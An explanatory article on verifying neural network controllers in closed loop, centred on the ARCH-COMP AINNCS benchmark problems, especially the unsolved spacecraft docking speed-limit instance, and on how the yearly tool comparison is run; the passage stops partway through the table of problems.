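# Benchmark problems for verifying neural network controllers in closed loop: spacecraft docking and what the comparisons show

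## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller in closed loop?

Verifying a neural network controller in closed loop means trying to prove mathematically that the machine it controls, such as a car or a spacecraft, will obey a stated rule from every starting state in some set. The network reads the machine's state and outputs a command, for example an acceleration or a thrust. The machine moves in response, and the network reads the new state. Because each output changes the next input, the proof has to cover the network and the machine together.

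Several research groups write tools that attempt such proofs automatically. They compare the tools on a small set of shared control problems, chiefly in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verifying continuous systems and hybrid systems (those that mix continuous motion with discrete switching). Its category for neural network controllers, AINNCS, ran for the eighth time in 2026. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools attempted twelve problems. One of the twelve, in which a spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions, has fairly simple dynamics but is still unsolved.

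### Plant, controller and sampling

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, for instance positions and velocities, and a differential equation gives the state's rate of change:

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here u is the control input, which the controller chooses. In a neural network control system, a network N supplies it, so u = N(x). N is a feedforward network, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns max(0, y) for an input y. Others are smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

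Controllers usually run on digital hardware, so the network acts only at discrete times. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) sets out the usual model, known as sample-and-hold. Every T seconds, a sampler reads the state and the network computes a command, which a component called a zero-order hold keeps constant until the next sample. The command is therefore u(t) = N(x(jT)) for jT ≤ t < (j+1)T.

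Between samples, the plant runs on a command computed from an earlier state, which can determine whether the system satisfies a rule. In one of the competition's problems, the angle of an inverted pendulum must stay in a given range from 0.5 s to 1 s after the start. Three tools proved that the controller achieves this when it updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model the network as updating its command continuously. The same controller then fails, because a run from the upper corner of the starting region does not enter the range in time.

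For theoretical purposes, it is often enough to look at the state once per control step. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) define the plant as a function P. At each control step k, the network computes u_k = N(x_{k-1}), and the next state is x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k).

### What has to be proved

A verification problem adds an initial set, a horizon and a specification to the loop. The initial set contains all the starting states for which the proof must hold. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of control steps, that the proof covers. The specification is the property to be proved.

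The competition's adaptive cruise control problem is a simple example. A neural network controls the acceleration of a car that is following another car when the front car suddenly slows down. The network has five layers of 20 neurons, and its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative velocity. At the start, the front car is between positions 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the rear car is between positions 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. (The competition report doesn't give units for these values, but they are presumably metres and metres per second.) Both accelerations start at zero, so the initial set is a box with four free dimensions. The initial gap between the cars is between 79 and 100.

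The specification requires that the gap never fall below 10 + 1.4·v for 5 s, where v is the speed of the car behind. At a speed of 30, the minimum gap is 52, so the rule is much stricter than avoiding a collision. The controller updates its command every 0.1 s, which makes 50 control steps. All four tools proved the property, and the slowest, again immrax with continuous feedback, took about three seconds.

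Keeping a distance is a safety or "avoid" property: the state must stay out of an unsafe set throughout the horizon. A "reach" property requires the state to arrive in a goal set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the two as follows, with I for the initial set, G for the goal set and A(t) for the unsafe states at step t:

- Reach: for every x in I there is a step t within the horizon at which the trajectory from x lies in G.
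- Avoid: at every step t within the horizon, no trajectory from I is in A(t).

Some problems require the system both to avoid unsafe states and to reach a goal. In the competition's navigation task, a robot must stay clear of an obstacle for six seconds and be in a goal region at the end of that time.

### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the cruise controller from many starting points can reveal a violation, but it cannot prove that there are none, because the initial set is a continuum and any finite number of runs leaves some starting points untested. Even a grid with 100 values for each of the four free quantities, which needs 100 million simulations, leaves gaps between neighbouring points. Extending the results to those gaps would require a proof that nearby starting points lead to similar behaviour of the network and the plant.

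The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, explored replacing its large lookup table with a set of neural networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) mention in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They considered this insufficient to prove that the networks, which are continuous functions, never behave incorrectly.

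A proof works with sets instead of single runs. The reachable set at time t consists of all states that the system can reach at t from the initial set. If the reachable set does not intersect the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon, the system is safe. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) notes that nobody can compute the reachable set exactly for general nonlinear systems, so tools compute an over-approximation, which certainly contains the reachable set and may contain more. At each control step, the paper's method, which the competition tool CORA uses, first encloses all the commands that the network could give for the current set of states. It then encloses all the states that the plant could reach under those commands and uses this enclosure as the starting set for the next step.

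Let R be the true reachable set, R⁺ the over-approximation and U the unsafe set. R lies inside R⁺, so if R⁺ does not intersect U, neither does R. Likewise, if all of R⁺ lies inside a goal set G at some time, so does all of R. (This condition is slightly stronger than the reach property above, which lets different trajectories arrive at different times.) Extra states in R⁺ do not invalidate the proof, but a missing state would, which is why researchers insist on soundness, meaning that a tool never declares a false property proved.

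The controller must also be safe between samples. A car could come too close at 0.15 s and be back at a safe distance when the next sample is taken at 0.2 s. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore use two enclosures per control step. One contains all possible states at the next sample, and the other, which they call a tube, contains every possible state on the way there. They call a controller certified safe to a horizon H if the tubes of the first H steps all miss the unsafe set. The certificate normally ends at H, but it extends to all future time if the set computed for one step lies entirely inside the set for the step before, because the system then can't reach any states outside those already covered.

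### Verified, falsified, unknown

Two of the three answers a tool can give in the competition are "verified" and "falsified". "Verified" means that the tool has proved the specification for the whole initial set. "Falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, a single starting state from which the system breaks the specification. In the competition's airplane problem, for example, the tool JuliaReach started from the corner of the initial set where every coordinate has its highest value, and the airplane left its permitted range within seven control steps.

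An ordinary simulation that appears to break the specification is not quite a proof of a violation, because a numerical solver returns approximate states and its error could be the cause. CORA therefore simulates random runs first, and if one breaks the specification, it repeats that run with a rigorous enclosure around it. JuliaReach does something similar from a chosen starting point.

The tool returns "unknown" in all other cases. Typically, the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, and the tool cannot tell whether a real trajectory enters the overlap or the overlap contains only surplus states. The surplus can also grow from one control step to the next, so a method that is precise over a short horizon may be too imprecise over a long one. Kresse and colleagues state that failure to certify a controller does not imply that it is unsafe.

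In the competition, for example, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that has to climb to a given altitude and stay there, while CORA verified the same controller on the same initial set in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, the fourth tool, did so in just under an hour. On one of the two double pendulum controllers, CORA returned "unknown" while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both found a proof. In these cases, "unknown" reflected the precision of one method on one problem. When no tool has found a proof or a counterexample, as with the docking spacecraft, the controller may be safe or unsafe, and simulations that look fine are only weak evidence that it is safe.

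### Checking the network alone

Much of the research on verifying neural networks does not include the plant. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) noted that recent formal analysis had mostly treated networks in isolation, for example as image classifiers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) gives the standard form of this open-loop problem, which is to show that the network's output N(x) is outside a set P of unsafe outputs for every x in an input set X. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers problems of this kind.

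Many closed-loop tools rely on an open-loop method. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) argued that good methods for enclosing a plant's states already existed, and that the key problem was enclosing the network's outputs. But an open-loop property of a controller is weak evidence that the closed loop is safe, as ACAS Xu shows.

The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Given the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, a network scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn). Katz and colleagues used their tool, Reluplex, to check properties of single networks. Two of these properties concern an intruder directly ahead and require that the network never advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they applied to.

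These properties are sensible, but they do not establish that the aircraft miss each other. That depends on how fast the aircraft turns and on the advisory one second later, which may be different. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method rounds the state to a grid before it enters the network, so the network can be analysed by running it on finitely many inputs. The method then works backwards from the unsafe states, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, to check whether any can be reached from a permitted starting state.

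Bak and Tran found paths that lead to a collision in the rounded version of the system. When they refined the grid, they also found cases where the original networks, without rounding, lead to a collision. These results are more worrying because the assumptions were generous, and a system ought to be safe at least under ideal conditions. However, the networks were an early prototype, and Bak and Tran could guarantee safety for the rounded version with a narrower range of aircraft speeds.

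A network can also fail an open-loop property and still behave acceptably. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and found that it could for 35 networks. This later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

### Two theoretical limits

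Even the open-loop problem is hard in the worst case. For a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether some permitted input gives an output within the constraints is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Verification is hard because each ReLU neuron can either pass its input on or return zero. Once the case of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and the question is an easy linear program, but n neurons can have 2^n combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness with Reluplex. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These results concern the worst case. On the ACAS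 Xu networks, Reluplex never had to nest its case distinctions anywhere near 300 deep, though a few of its queries timed out.

Closing the loop can also make verification undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that reachability is undecidable for quite simple hybrid systems, such as finite-state machines with clocks and a single stopwatch. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that the problem remains undecidable for a neural network controller even when the plant only turns the network's output into the next state. Their network takes three inputs, the current line of a simple program and the values of its two counters, and outputs the three updated values after executing that line. The loop therefore runs the whole program, and the state reaches the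 target set exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program of this type.

The construction depends on an unlimited number of steps. For a ReLU network, a starting region bounded by linear constraints and a suitably simple plant, an algorithm can compute the states after each step in turn and check them against the unsafe set. It will eventually detect any unsafe loop but may run forever on a safe one. All twelve problems in the 2026 competition fix a horizon, the longest being 40 s, so this theorem does not rule out solving them. They are difficult because the enclosures must stay tight enough through every control step up to the horizon.

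## What is the spacecraft docking problem?

In the docking problem, a neural network steers a small spacecraft, the deputy, towards a second, passive spacecraft, the chief, while both orbit the Earth. The deputy has to obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer to the chief. The task in the competition is to prove that the deputy stays within the limit for 40 seconds, starting from every state in a given set.

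### Origin

Autonomous rendezvous has gone wrong in practice. Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, give the example of NASA's DART spacecraft, which was to meet the MUBLCOM satellite in 2005. About 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, DART ran out of propellant, and it hit the satellite while aborting. The $110 million project met 11 of its 27 objectives.

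Chan and Mitra proposed a benchmark at the ARCH workshop, which also hosts the competition. They took it from an existing challenge scenario for rendezvous, proximity operations and docking. A 500 kg spacecraft approaches a target in geostationary orbit from about a kilometre away. Closer than 100 m, it must stay inside a cone and fly slower than 5 cm/s. Its conventional controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix to get the thrust, using one matrix above 100 m and another below. Chan and Mitra chose these matrices with the safety limits in mind, but this design method does not guarantee that the spacecraft obeys those limits, so they still needed a proof. They verified most versions of the problem over a four-hour horizon, using existing tools and one of their own.

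The linear controller makes verification much easier. It computes the thrust as a matrix times the state, so the plant and controller together form a linear system, and every trajectory is a combination of a few basic ones. Chan and Mitra's tool can therefore represent the reachable set of this four-dimensional system exactly with only five simulations, as long as the controller does not switch matrices. This method doesn't work when a neural network computes the thrust.

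Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues posed the version of the docking problem with a neural network in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a network controls a simulated machine by trial and error, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward. Researchers compare these algorithms on shared simulations called environments. Ravaioli and colleagues saw no standard set of environments for aerospace, and many existing environments had no safety constraints. They also pointed out that small differences in the rewards or the permitted actions can drastically change a task's difficulty. Their set includes spacecraft docking and aircraft formation flight, and they named neural network verification as one of its intended uses.

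The work is part of a US Air Force Research Laboratory research programme. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), the docking tasks were inspired by earlier rendezvous problems for hybrid control, probably the scenario that Chan and Mitra used. The two benchmarks share the same equations of motion but differ in spacecraft, orbit and controller.

### Hill's frame and the equations of motion

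Both spacecraft travel at more than 7 km/s, but docking depends only on the small difference between their motions. Engineers therefore describe the deputy's motion in Hill's frame, a coordinate system with the chief at its origin. The x axis points away from the Earth and the y axis points along the chief's direction of travel, so the frame rotates once per orbit. In the two-dimensional version, both spacecraft stay in the same orbital plane, so the state is the deputy's position (s_x, s_y) and velocity (s_x', s_y') in that plane.

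The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations give the deputy's acceleration in this frame:

s_x'' = 3n²·s_x + 2n·s_y' + F_x/m

s_y'' = −2n·s_x' + F_y/m

The network outputs the thrust forces F_x and F_y. The deputy's mass m is 12 kg. The mean motion n is the chief's angular speed around the Earth, 0.001027 rad/s. One orbit therefore takes about 102 minutes, which corresponds to an altitude of roughly 850 km.

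The term 3n²·s_x combines two effects. Because the frame rotates, a deputy above the chief has an outward centrifugal acceleration of n²·s_x. Gravity also weakens with height, so the Earth pulls on the deputy less than on the chief, by about 2n²·s_x for small distances. The deputy therefore tends to drift further from the chief's altitude, whether it starts above or below. The second equation has no term in s_y because the two effects cancel along the orbit. The centrifugal acceleration is n²·s_y away from the chief, but gravity points towards the centre of the Earth and so pulls the deputy back by almost the same amount.

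The terms 2n·s_y' and −2n·s_x' are the Coriolis acceleration, which also comes from the rotation of the frame. It changes the deputy's direction but not its speed.

These orbital effects are small over 40 seconds, during which the frame turns only 2.4 degrees. The first term is about 0.0003 m/s² at s_x = 106 m, and each Coriolis term is about 0.0006 m/s² at a velocity of 0.28 m/s. A thrust of 1 N accelerates the deputy by 0.083 m/s², over a hundred times as much as any of these terms.

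The equations are also linear. If the thrust is constant between samples, they have an exact solution made of sines, cosines and simple polynomials. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses this solution to compute the next state. Given the thrust for every state, a verification tool could compute the plant's motion over a control step with hardly any error, so the difficulty is in bounding the network's output.

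### The speed limit

The specification limits the deputy's speed according to its distance from the chief:

√(s_x'² + s_y'²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(s_x² + s_y²)

or |v| ≤ 0.2 + 2n|s| for short. The limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief and rises by about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance. It is 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.51 m/s at 150 m.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) explains that the rule forces the deputy to slow down as it approaches so that it does not crash. The constant 0.2 is the highest permitted docking speed. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) adds that a lower speed near the chief reduces the risk if a fault occurs. The 2024 paper keeps the 0.2 m/s but uses a slope of 7.5n, which would allow 0.97 m/s at 100 m. The slope 2n is therefore a design choice and does not follow from the orbital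 mechanics.

The limit is physically easy to obey. If the deputy is 99 m from the chief and flies straight towards it at 0.40 m/s, the limit falls by about 0.0008 m/s every second, and slowing down at this rate takes a braking force of only 0.01 N.

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) gives a more general condition for a cap on each velocity component. The deputy can always keep to the cap if its maximum thrust acceleration is at least 3n²·r_max + 2n·v_max, where r_max is the maximum distance and v_max is the cap. For 150 m and 0.51 m/s, the required acceleration is 0.0015 m/s², and a 1 N thruster provides 55 times as much. A suitable controller could therefore keep the deputy within the speed limit, but it is an open question whether this network always does.

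Training does not guarantee that the network will keep the spacecraft within the speed limit. According to Mandal and colleagues, the original rewards depend on docking successfully, getting closer, respecting the speed limit and saving propellant. Training therefore encourages the network to respect the limit, but the network may still learn to exceed it slightly to do better on the other goals.

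### The network and its thrust limit

SafeRL, the software that contains the original environments, gives the two-dimensional deputy 1 N thrusters in the positive and negative x and y directions. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes the same environment and likewise restricts each force to values between −1 and 1. (It gives the unit as m/s², but its equations divide the value by the mass, so it must mean newtons.)

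The last layer of a network can produce any number, so something has to enforce this range. The original environment used hard clipping, which leaves a raw output y unchanged between −1 and 1 and replaces anything outside with the nearer end:

F = max(−1, min(1, y))

Sasaki and colleagues report that, for the competition, the network's trainers replaced this with soft clipping, F = tanh(y), which approaches −1 and 1 gradually. It returns 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.995 for an input of 3. The trainers also reduced the network's inputs to the deputy's position and velocity, removing the deputy's current speed and the current speed limit.

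Descriptions of the competition network differ slightly. Sasaki and colleagues report two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and a linear output layer, with pre-processing and post-processing added as linear layers. JuliaReach's documentation page *Spacecraft Docking* lists four hidden layers of 4, 256, 256 and 4 neurons and an output layer of two. The first and fourth layers are linear, and the rest use tanh. The two descriptions agree if the small linear layers are the added processing and the final tanh is the soft clipping. JuliaReach passes the two outputs to the plant without rescaling, so the thrust on each axis presumably stays between −1 and 1 N, as in the original environment.

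An actuator is saturated when it is at its limit and cannot respond to a larger command. Saturation helps a verification tool because it limits the thrust to 1 N on either axis, however loosely the tool encloses the earlier layers. But this bound alone is far too weak for a proof, because over 40 seconds it leaves each velocity component uncertain by 3.3 m/s in either direction and each coordinate by 67 m.

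The tool therefore has to track how the thrust depends on the state, and saturation makes this harder. The thrust rises with the raw output in the middle of its range but hardly changes near the ends. Tools commonly enclose such a curve between two parallel straight lines. If the raw output ranges from −3 to 3, the narrowest band that contains tanh still leaves an uncertainty of ±0.32 N, compared with ±0.055 N for raw outputs from −1 to 1. Tools can reduce these errors by splitting the initial set or using curved bounds, but both take more computation.

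Hard clipping is worse by this measure, with an uncertainty of ±0.5 N for raw outputs from −3 to 3. It also has corners at −1 and 1, where it is not differentiable. Some tools represent sets with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, note that the basic arithmetic for Taylor models cannot handle the ReLU function because of its corner. Hard clipping has the same problem because it equals ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1) − 1. Smooth clipping avoids this problem, and it requires no extra type of function from a tool for this network because the hidden layers already use tanh.

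### The competition instance and its margin

In the competition, the network updates its thrust once per second, so the horizon of 40 s contains 40 control steps. The initial set is a four-dimensional box:

- s_x and s_y are each between 70 and 106 m.
- s_x' and s_y' are each between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

The nearest corner of the position range is 99 m from the chief and the farthest is 150 m away. This is similar to the *Ablation Study* environment, where the deputy starts 100 to 150 m away but always at rest. In the competition, the deputy may start out moving in any direction, in some cases at almost the speed limit.

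The limit is lowest at the nearest corner, where s_x = s_y = 70:

0.2 + 2 · 0.001027 · √(70² + 70²) ≈ 0.4033 m/s

The speed is greatest when both velocity components have magnitude 0.28:

√(0.28² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.3960 m/s

The initial set contains states with both properties, and their speed is only 0.0074 m/s below the limit. If 0.28 were replaced by 0.29, the speed would be 0.410 m/s and the specification would be false at the start. At the farthest corner, the margin for the same velocity is much wider, at 0.11 m/s.

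Thrust can use up the small margin quickly. Suppose the deputy starts at (70, 70) with velocity (−0.28, −0.28), flying straight towards the chief. If its thrusters are off for the first second, the speed limit falls by 0.0008 m/s because the distance shrinks, and the orbital terms slow the deputy by a little under 0.0002 m/s. About 0.0067 m/s of the margin is left.

Now suppose that the thrusters push the deputy forwards with a force F on each axis. Over one second, this raises its speed by √2·F/12. The speed stays within the limit only if

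F ≤ 12 · 0.0067/√2 ≈ 0.057 N

which is less than 6% of the maximum thrust. To prove the property for this starting state, a tool must show that the network does not push forwards harder than this.

How much error the tool can tolerate depends on the thrust the network actually commands there. If it commands no thrust, an overestimate of 0.06 N per axis is enough to put the over-approximation above the limit, although the real deputy is below it. The band of ±0.055 N around the final tanh would account for nearly all of that 0.06 N, even if the tool enclosed all the earlier layers perfectly. If the network brakes at full thrust, the tool can be wrong by more than 1 N and still succeed. If the tool can only bound the thrust between −1 and 1 N, its over-approximation crosses the limit after 0.06 s, long before the network takes its second sample.

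The square roots in the specification can also cause errors. Many methods work only with linear constraints, so their users replace the circle of permitted velocities with a polygon. Chan and Mitra used an octagon for their limit of 5 cm/s. Mandal and colleagues bound the speed by measuring the velocity along evenly spaced directions and multiplying the largest result by a correction factor. With eight directions, the upper bound for the fastest starting states would be 0.429 m/s, so the tool could not prove that they respect the limit even at time zero. They use 400 directions, which reduces the error to about 0.00001 m/s.

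JuliaReach's documentation uses an easier version, with velocity components between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s. The smallest margin is then 0.205 m/s, 28 times the margin in the competition instance, and JuliaReach proves the property.

### Arrival is not part of the specification

Despite its name, the competition problem does not involve checking whether the deputy docks. In the original task, the deputy succeeds when it comes within 0.5 m of the chief. It cannot do this within the competition's 40 s horizon if it obeys the speed limit. Starting from the nearest corner, it can get at most 16 m closer in that time, which leaves it more than 80 m away. Even if it flew at the limit throughout, it would need over five and a half minutes to reach the docking region.

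The specification doesn't require the deputy to make any progress towards the chief, so a controller that brought the deputy to rest and held it there would satisfy it. The network does have to brake in some cases. If it never fired the thrusters, a deputy that started at the nearest corner and flew straight towards the chief at 0.396 m/s would exceed the speed limit after about 11 s. Arrival needs a separate proof. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) attempt to prove both arrival and compliance with the speed limit for their own docking controllers.

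## Why do researchers share small problems, and how is the yearly comparison run?

In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) pointed out that only a handful of papers had dealt with verifying neural network controllers in closed loop, and that the field had no common set of problems on which to compare methods. They proposed such a set at the ARCH workshop, where the AINNCS category of the competition started the same year.

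### Reasons for a shared set

The 2019 problems brought together examples from scattered sources. A quadrotor came from the paper on the tool Verisig, and the adaptive cruise controller came from the developers of another tool, NNV. Eight more systems came from a paper by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan. Three others, including an underpowered car that must build momentum to climb a hill, came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

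When every group uses its own examples, readers can't separate the quality of a method from the choice of example. If one tool proves a car safe in ten seconds and another needs a minute for a pendulum, the first tool may be better or the car may be the easier problem. Researchers who publish a new method also have a reason to show problems on which it works. Shared problems let readers compare methods directly and see some of the failures that researchers might otherwise leave out.

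Shared problems let researchers compare tools across years, as the cruise controller shows. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 305 seconds on average to verify it with NNV on a desktop computer. The four tools in the 2026 competition took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds with the same initial set, minimum distance and network size. Faster hardware explains part of the difference, and the fastest tool, immrax, solved the variant with continuous feedback. But even the slowest tool was nearly a hundred times faster than NNV in 2019.

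The problems are also deliberately small. The systems in the 2019 proposal had two to six state variables, and their networks had between eleven and a few hundred neurons. With a small system, researchers can change one element and see how that affects the analysis. The cruise controller, for instance, originally came with four networks of 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers, all for the same car and the same rule. If a tool can handle three layers but not ten, the difficulty comes from the network rather than the car model.

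The competition's navigation task applies the same idea to training. It includes two controllers of equal size for the same robot and obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using single states. The second was trained on whole sets of states so that it would respond similarly to similar states. In 2026, CORA verified the second controller in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the first, and succeeded only by repeatedly splitting the initial set. This suggests that training can greatly affect how hard a controller is to verify, even if its size stays the same.

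Small systems can still be hard to verify. The double pendulum's controllers have only 50 hidden neurons each, yet JuliaReach took 14 minutes to verify the one that CORA could not. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had warned in 2019 that simply joining a tool for differential equations to a tool for neural networks leads to severe overestimation. Developers can study this problem on a pendulum without first having to handle a large network.

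### The competition from 2019 to 2026

AINNCS stands for "Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems". According to *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), NNV, Sherlock and Verisig took part in the first edition and attempted five problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) recall in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that the tools verified fewer than two problems each on average. This figure includes two cases in which the controller was modified because one tool did not support the original activation function.

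The set grew from seven problems in 2021 to ten in 2022, and spacecraft docking was one of the new ones. CORA and a tool called POLAR joined NNV and JuliaReach. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the share of verified instances rose from 60% to 75% that year, although the problems had become more complex. Docking was the only problem that none of the four tools solved.

POLAR did not return in 2023. The remaining three tools attempted the same ten problems, and two of them verified more instances than the year before. In 2024, CROWN-Reach and GoTube joined, bringing the number of entrants to five. GoTube is a statistical tool, and its developers ran it with a confidence level of 90%. A "verified" result from GoTube is therefore weaker than a proof, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues admit that the comparison with the other tools may not be fair.

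The organisers also added two problems in 2024, the navigation task and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. They changed the specifications of three older problems, in some cases to make them harder. The single pendulum was probably one of these. In 2023, its starting angle could be as large as 1.2 radians, and POLAR had shown in 2022 that the controller broke the rule. The limit is now 1.175 radians, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach can all prove that the controller obeys the rule.

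The smaller initial set probably made the task harder for the tools, because they must now produce a proof instead of a single counterexample. Normally, a smaller initial set makes a problem easier.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) again lists five tools, with immrax in place of GoTube. NNV was absent in 2026, so none of the original three tools took part in the latest edition, but some newer entrants reuse parts of earlier ones. For example, POLAR and CROWN-Reach both use the Flow* library to analyse the plant.

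The organisers kept the twelve problems unchanged in 2025 and 2026 because, according to Sasaki and colleagues, several are still open and a stable set lets the community track progress from year to year. In 2026, the list of verified, falsified and unknown instances was almost the same as in 2025, and the main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries, which cut its time on one problem from 232 to 66 seconds and on another from 40 to 14 minutes.

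CORA could not verify the navigation task's ordinary controller in 2024 but now can, and its time for the quadrotor has fallen from 215 to 33 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues would like future editions to include harder problems, with larger networks, more complex plants or more demanding specifications.

### How the organisers run the comparison

Participants choose the problems together in a forum on the ARCH website, where anyone can register. Each team then packages its tool as a Docker image, which contains the program and all the software it needs to run, and uploads it to a server. The server runs the tool and returns the results immediately.

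Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, introduced shared hardware to make the comparison fairer. All tools now run on the same 64-core server with 995 GB of memory. Before that, the developers ran the tools on their own computers. In 2022, POLAR's developers used an Apple M1 machine with 8 GB of memory, while NNV ran on a desktop processor with 64 GB. Even on the same server, running times depend partly on the programming language, since CORA, for example, is written in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia.

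Teams must submit their tools before the report is written, and the organisers publish the code and the results. The developers of all four tools helped write the 2026 report, so each team describes its own successes and failures.

The rules let teams choose different settings for each problem and skip problems. In 2026, the CORA team reported results for all twelve problems, the CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach teams for eleven each, and the immrax team for five. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed adding an "out of the box" comparison, in which the tools would be run on unseen problems and their developers could not adjust the settings. In the 2026 edition, teams could still tune their tools to known problems.

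The organisers do not rank the tools. In 2019, they explained that the problems were diverse and that it was the competition's first edition. In later reports, they attribute the decision to the competition's purpose, which is to give an overview of what existing tools can do. Ordinary papers rarely provide such an overview because journals and conferences usually expect a new technique.

Sasaki and colleagues also warn that, because the participants had to compromise to reach a consensus on the problems, "some tools may benefit more from the presented choice than others". They do not name these tools, but VerticalCAS shows how a problem can favor some tools.

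VerticalCAS advises a pilot once per second to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which network computes the next advisory. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations that follow the advice. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach had built-in support for several networks and discrete time steps, so their developers wrote special algorithms for this problem. Immrax has no results on this problem.

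The original specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make. With three accelerations to choose from at each of ten steps, there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. The organisers therefore permit a simplified version, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The three tools that attempted VerticalCAS in 2026 all used this version. Any near collision they find is also possible in the original system, because the pilot could have made the same choices, but a proof of safety covers only the rule that was used.

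### The twelve problems

The table below lists the problems of the 2026 competition, as Sasaki and colleagues define them. Their definitions omit some network sizes, so those for the pendulums, the airplane and the first TORA controller come from the 2022 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, on the assumption that these networks have not changed since. In the controller column, "3 × 20" means three hidden layers of 20 neurons. "Stay" means that the state must remain within a permitted range.

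| Problem | State variables | Controller | Control period | Horizon | Specification | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.1 s | 5 s (50 steps) | Avoid | The minimum distance depends on the car's speed |
| TORA (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 × 100; two of 3 × 20 | 1 s; 0.5 s | 20 s (20 steps); 5 s (10 steps) | Stay; reach | Three controllers with different activation functions |
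| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.2 s | 10 s (50 steps) | Reach | A small unknown disturbance, and arrival only at the last moment |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the previous advisory | Nine of 5 × 20 | 1 s | 10 s (10 steps) | Avoid | Several networks, and a pilot who can choose |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 0.05 s | 1 s (20 steps) | Stay, from 0.5 s onwards | The angle must enter the range in time |
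| Double pendulum | 4 | Two of 2 × 25 | 0.05 s; 0.02 s | 1 s; 0.4 s (20 steps each) | Stay | Two linked arms that strongly affect each other |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 neurons | 0.1 s | 2 s (20 steps) | Stay | Many state variables and six commands |
| Attitude control (rotation of a rigid body) | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 3 s (30 steps) | Avoid | Products of up to three state variables in the equations |
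| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 5 s (50 steps) | Reach and stay | Many state variables, linked by sines and cosines |
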